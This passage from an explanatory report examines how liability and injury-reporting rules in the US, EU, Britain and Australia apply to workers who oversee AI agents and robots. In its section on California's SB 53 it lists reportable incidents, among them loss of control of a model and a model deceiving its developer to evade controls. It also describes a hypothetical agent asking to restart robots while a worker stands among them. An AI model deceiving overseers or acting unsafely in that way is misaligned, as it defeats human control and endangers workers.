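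A worker whom a company calls a contractor may still legally be an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A platform that sells AI evaluation and tells reviewers how to score each answer would struggle to meet the first two conditions. In states that weigh more factors, the result is harder to predict, and a sick worker may have to argue about employment status for months before anyone considers the illness.

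If Ruth works for the retailer through a staffing company, the staffing company's insurer pays, even though the retailer decided how many agents she would watch. The retailer's own premiums may not change. She might be able to sue the retailer as a third party, but many states extend the exclusive remedy rule to a client that controls a worker's daily tasks.

In Kenya, the moderators wanted the court to recognise Meta as their employer so that it would be responsible for them. In an American negligence suit, the same finding could protect the client company, so Ruth's lawyer might have to argue that the retailer had little control over her. That argument would be hard to reconcile with her complaint that the retailer's settings made her ill.

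### What changes in Europe on December 9

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 also lets a worker harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, regardless of who employs the worker. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

The new directive differs from the 1985 one in two ways that matter for overseers. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI software that a customer uses over the internet, and so avoids the argument in *Holbrook*. It also includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" in its definition of personal injury, so certified depression that needs treatment could qualify, but ordinary stress would not.

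The rules on evidence may be the most useful part for someone in Omar's position. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. The Directive could therefore give an injured worker a way to obtain a self-evolving machine's safety records, which the Machinery Regulation lets only national authorities demand.

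Ruth would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software that sends an overseer four urgent requests at once, with no way to pause them, might be defective, but no exposure standard exists for her to compare the queue with. The vendor would reply that its agents worked exactly as described and that the retailer chose to give her six of them. Under the Directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim because someone else's conduct also contributed to the harm, but this helps Ruth only after she has proved that the software was defective and that it caused her illness.

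The old rules still cover products already on the market, which at first will include most of the software that overseers use. However, a substantial modification can bring a product under the new Directive, and a software update may qualify. A vendor that changes its agents every month may therefore come under the Directive long before a robot maker replaces its machines.

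## Whether injury and incident reports would show the harm

Testing any of the four views requires records of injuries and illnesses, which employers are usually responsible for keeping. If existing duties are enough, injuries linked to AI should stay rare. If overseers need a limit on their workload, those without one should be falling ill more often than those with one.

### The American injury log

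American employers must log a work-related injury or illness that leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. eCFR's *General recording criteria* lists bandages, hot packs and massage as first aid, but stitches and physical therapy are medical treatment. A broken bone always goes in the log, even if the worker is back the next morning. Omar's employer would have to log a broken arm, and would have to log his shoulder problem once he starts physical therapy.

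Employers must report only the worst cases directly to OSHA. eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* gives an employer eight hours to report a death and 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospitalisation. A hospitalisation counts only if the worker is admitted for treatment, not just observation, within 24 hours of the accident. If a robot breaks Omar's arm and the emergency department sets it and sends him home, his employer does not have to report the injury to OSHA, but it would have to if a surgeon admitted him that evening to pin the bone.

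OSHA generally does not require injury logs from employers with ten or fewer employees or from those in industries it lists as low-hazard. The list includes business support services, which covers call centres, so an outsourcing company that employs Ruth may not have to log even a broken wrist. Gaps in the logs also carry over into national statistics, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 SOII Long Form* directs employers to their OSHA records when they fill in the government's annual injury survey.

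### The Exxon ruling on mental illness

Until July 2026, an American employer had to log some mental illnesses. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that depression or an anxiety disorder was recordable if the employee volunteered an opinion from a suitably trained professional that the illness was work-related. The case also had to meet one of the ordinary recording criteria, such as days away from work. Visits solely for counselling do not count as medical treatment, so someone who saw a therapist every week but never missed a shift could be left out of the log.

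A court struck down this rule in a case that began with a refinery fire. Judge Wilson (2026), in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, recounts how a technician at Exxon's plant in Baytown, Texas, twice entered a burning unit in December 2021 to show firefighters which valves to close. Two clinical social workers and his own doctor diagnosed PTSD, but Exxon decided that none of them had the right training. The technician then found a fourth professional through Exxon's employee assistance programme, who made the same diagnosis and recommended six more months off work. Exxon asked him to see a doctor it had chosen, and he refused. After reading his file, she concluded that he did not have work-related PTSD. Exxon left the case out of its log, and OSHA cited the company, with a penalty of $691.

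On July 21, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside both the citation and the rule. Congress had told OSHA to require records of "work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses", except minor injuries that need only first aid and do not involve things like loss of consciousness, restricted work or a job transfer. Wilson thought these exceptions most naturally describe physical harm, and read "illnesses" as physical too. OSHA pointed to a 1961 dictionary that defined illness as an unhealthy condition of "body or mind", but Wilson considered that dictionary unreliable.

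The argument from the exceptions seems weak, because a mental illness can also require treatment or keep someone from working, as the technician's did. But since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, OSHA has had to show that its reading of a statute is the best one, not just a reasonable one.

Lawyers disagree about where the ruling applies. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down OSHA’s Workplace Mental Illness Recordkeeping Rule* (2026) concludes that federal OSHA can no longer enforce the rule anywhere. The firm adds that about half the states run their own safety programmes, and that most of these have matching rules, which the decision does not automatically repeal. Pillsbury, another law firm, says only that the ruling applies "at least" in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Labor Department petitioned the court on September 4 to restore the rule, arguing that a direct challenge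 to it should start in a lower court. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026), the department did not ask the judges to reconsider their reading of the statute.

Ruth's depression, which developed over a year of refund requests, would probably not have been logged under the old rule, since the technician was left out of the log even with four diagnoses after a fire. The number of mental illnesses in American logs was therefore a bad measure of the problem even before the ruling.

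### Britain and Australia

Under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR), British employers must report deaths, certain serious injuries (including most fractures), and accidents that keep a worker from normal duties for more than seven days. They must also report six named diseases, occupational cancers, illnesses from biological agents, and certain dangerous occurrences, which are incidents that could have killed or seriously injured someone.

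HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) proposes making 13 more diseases reportable, including silicosis and hearing loss caused by noise. None is a mental illness, and HSE left out work-related stress because it is hard to define in a way that employers would apply consistently. Omar's shoulder would not be reportable either, because the list covers tendonitis only in the hand or forearm, and months of reaching do not count as an accident. HSE closed the consultation on July 7, and any change to the law needs the wider government's agreement.

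HSE's case for adding silicosis also applies well to stress. Doctors already send anonymous reports of lung disease to a research scheme, which reveals trends but not the workplaces where people fell ill. Coroners name the workplace, but only after a death. HSE learns about stress from a confidential household survey, which likewise cannot lead an inspector to a particular employer. Each year, about 679,000 British workers develop a new illness that they believe work caused or made worse, while HSE receives around 1,500 reports of ill health under RIDDOR.

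Australia's amended model law gets around the problem of definition by counting days off work, which is easier for an employer than defining stress. The law already required businesses to notify the regulator immediately of deaths, serious injuries and illnesses, and dangerous incidents. In December 2025, Safe Work Australia published amendments that add any absence of 15 or more consecutive calendar days due to a work-related physical or psychological injury or illness. OHS Reps' *MODEL WHS ACT AMENDMENTS TO INCLUDE PSYCH HAZARD INCIDENTS* gives the wording, which requires the absence to be "reasonably attributable" to an injury or illness that the business's activities caused, so an employer may still dispute the cause. The duty also applies once a worker tells the business that a doctor thinks the absence will probably last that long.

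The amendments should help Omar as well. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they widen the definition of a serious injury to cover bone fractures. Safe Work Australia says they also widen the definition of a dangerous incident to cover some incidents involving mobile plant, which could include his robots. Global Workplace Insider (2025) reports that a new category of "violent incident" covers physical and sexual assaults that expose someone to a serious risk of psychological harm. This category seems to fit a nurse attacked by a patient better than an overseer who watches an attack on a screen. None of these changes takes effect in a state or territory until it amends its own law.

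### Whether a report would mention the AI system

For each case in the log, an American employer completes OSHA's *Injury and Illness Incident Report* (2004) or an equivalent form within seven days. The OSHA form has no box for a robot or an AI system. The employer describes in its own words what the employee was doing, what happened, the injury, and which object or substance directly caused the harm.

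For a broken arm, the natural answer to the last question is "mobile robot." No object directly harmed Omar's shoulder, and the instructions tell the employer to leave the space blank if the question does not apply. One of the sample answers for a gradual injury is "Worker developed soreness in wrist over time." An employer could follow that example and never mention the software that set the pace. Layne had to search written descriptions to find robot deaths because the records had no field that identified them. British statistics sort accidents into kinds, such as contact with moving machinery, but none is specific to robots or software.

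OSHA could add a question asking whether a robot or software directed, paced or took part in the work, and which version was running. But in a warehouse where software directs everyone, employers would answer yes for every injury, so the answer would be weak evidence that the software caused any of them. Researchers would also need to know how many hours people worked under each version, so that they could compare injury rates before and after an update.

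### Incident reports under AI laws

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the agency that polices products) in the country where it happened. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. An employer that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority. Few reports are likely before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

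Serious harm to a person's health counts as a serious incident. The Act does not exclude workers or limit "health" to the body, so a recruiter who had a breakdown while checking an AI system's rankings might qualify. But the harm has to result from an incident or malfunction, and a system that gives her too many applications to check may be working as its provider intended. The provider must also find a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Ruth's refund agents are probably not high-risk. Whether robot makers will have to report serious incidents may depend on the AI requirements that the EU has yet to add to the Machinery Regulation.

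American state laws deal with much larger disasters. California's SB 53 requires companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline falls to 24 hours, and the report goes to a suitable authority such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

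- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, roughly one of seriously harming more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

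One injured worker could be enough to require a report under the rule about loss of control. If the developer of such a model lost control of it, and a robot running on it broke Omar's arm as a result, the developer would have to report the incident. An injury caused by an ordinary failure to detect him would not qualify. Ruth's exhaustion is not a bodily injury, and her employer has no duty under SB 53 because it did not train the model. Members of the public can also submit reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only about the same four kinds of event.

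New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It gives large developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither office inspects workplaces.

### Three events

Three invented events can show how these rules apply. In the first, a warehouse robot breaks Omar's arm, the hospital sends him home the same day, and he misses three weeks of work. In the second, Ruth takes four weeks' leave with exhaustion, which her doctor attributes to her job. In the third, an AI agent that manages the warehouse floor requests permission to restart the robots while Omar is still standing among them, and the overseer on duty refuses with two seconds to spare.

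| Reporting rule | Omar's broken arm | Ruth's exhaustion | The refused restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA injury log | Yes | Not under the Exxon ruling, though some states may require it if she has a diagnosed mental illness | No |
| OSHA 24-hour report | No, because the hospital did not admit him | No | No |
| RIDDOR (Britain) | Yes | No | No |
| Australian model law as amended | Yes | Yes, because she is away for more than 15 days | Probably not, because the robots never moved |
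| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Unclear | Probably not | No, because nobody suffered harm |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the developer lost control of a powerful model | No | No |

No regulator would learn of the refused restart. Yet it might be the most useful of the three events to know about, because machines that start moving while someone is clearing a fault or picking up debris have killed people. The software would probably record the refusal, but the record would look like that of any other refusal, and nobody outside the company would have a reason to search for it.

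### How many injuries never reach the records

Even a "yes" in the table means only that the employer ought to make a record. Researchers estimate how many injuries are missing by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose employers in one town log 40 injuries in a year, the workers' compensation insurer has 60 claims, and 24 injuries appear on both lists. The logs contain 24 of the insurer's 60 cases, or 40%. If they also contain 40% of all injuries, the total is 100:

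$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 60}{24} = 100$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an injury more likely to be on the other. That is often wrong, because a manager who files a claim will probably also fill in the log. The true total is then higher than the estimate.

Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared several sets of Michigan records in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* They found that the national survey missed 61% of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses each year, and up to 68% when they used the method above. The data came from 1999 to 2001, and other states and methods have given lower figures. In 2018 the Labor Department's inspector general cited an OSHA estimate that employers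 might be failing to report half or more of severe injuries.

Some of the gap comes from pressure on health practitioners and workers. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report, and over a third said they had been pressured to give workers less treatment than the workers needed. Employers can leave an injury out of the log if it gets only first aid. Many practitioners also said that workers feared discipline for reporting an injury.

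HSE has estimated in the past that British employers report about half of the injuries to employees that they should. Clyde & Co's *An overview of HSE’s RIDDOR consultation* (2026) compares the 680,000 injuries that workers described in a household survey for 2024/25 with the 59,219 that employers reported, and takes the difference, at face value, as support for under-reporting. That difference overstates the under-reporting, because the survey includes many minor injuries that employers don't have to report.

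A search of injury logs can miss AI's role either because the employer never logged the injury or because the entry doesn't mention the software. If employers logged only 32% of injuries, as in the highest Michigan estimate, and a quarter of the entries for injuries in which software played a part mentioned it, a researcher searching the logs would find eight of every 100 such injuries.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

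Aviation has a well-tested way of learning from events like the refused restart. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

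The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, but because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how common a problem is.

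Parker gave a similar reason for confidentiality in his February testimony, saying that workers who fear discipline for speaking openly about safety, including about their own mistakes, will participate less in safety efforts. Ruth could report to a system like NASA's that she had nearly approved a bad refund because four requests arrived at once, and nobody could put the report in her personnel file.

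But copying the FAA's promise would not be enough to protect her. The promise addresses a pilot's fear of losing a licence, which the FAA controls, while an overseer has no licence and fears her employer. American airlines have a second type of programme that fits her case better. The airline, the FAA and usually the union agree in advance that employees who report honest mistakes through it will generally not face discipline. Few companies that use AI agents have a union to negotiate such an agreement, so the protection might have to come from a statute.

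### What public AI incident databases contain

Several public databases collect AI failures of all kinds. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone and relies mostly on news reports. In one early entry, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey reportedly punctured a can of bear repellent in December 2018, sending 24 workers to hospital. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news. It also tracks hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, so it could in principle include near misses.

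These databases are useful to designers as a list of failures to guard against, but they are poor at showing how often those failures happen. Journalists will report that a robot sent 24 people to hospital, but seldom that one picker broke an arm, and hardly ever that an overseer went on sick leave. An increase in entries might also mean only that reporters had become more interested in AI.

### Cost and exposure

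Employers object that more reporting means more paperwork. OSHA estimates that its incident form takes 22 minutes to complete, and HSE estimates 23.5 minutes for its own. HSE calculates that an average report of ill health costs the business £12.16, or £30.86 including the regulators' time. If all 679,000 new cases of ill health in Britain each year led to reports, the total would be about £21 million, of which businesses would pay about £8 million. This excludes the cost of investigating each case, and investigating an illness like Ruth's could take far longer than filling in the form.

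Vague rules also waste effort. In 2024/25, 7,742 RIDDOR reports, or 8.2% of the total, concerned events that the law did not require anyone to report. Unnecessary reports are a greater risk for near misses with AI agents, because an overseer may refuse dozens of requests a day. A workable rule would cover only refused requests that would have put someone in danger, and the software could fill in most of each report.

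The more serious objection is that a report can be used against the company that files it. Shoosmiths, a law firm, warns that more reporting under RIDDOR may lead to more intervention by the regulator and, in some cases, to civil claims or effects on insurance. HSE acknowledges that businesses may keep quiet about ill health to protect their reputations. Under OSHA's rules, recording an injury does not mean that anyone was at fault or broke a rule. That gives employers some reassurance, but a log with six similar shoulder injuries is still good evidence that the employer knew about the hazard.

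Regulators could treat injuries and near misses differently. An inspector needs to know where someone was hurt, so reports of injuries and long absences have to name the employer, even if this exposes it to claims. Confidentiality may be justified for near misses, because most people would not report them without it. However, an inspector who read about the refused restart in a confidential database would not know which warehouse to visit.
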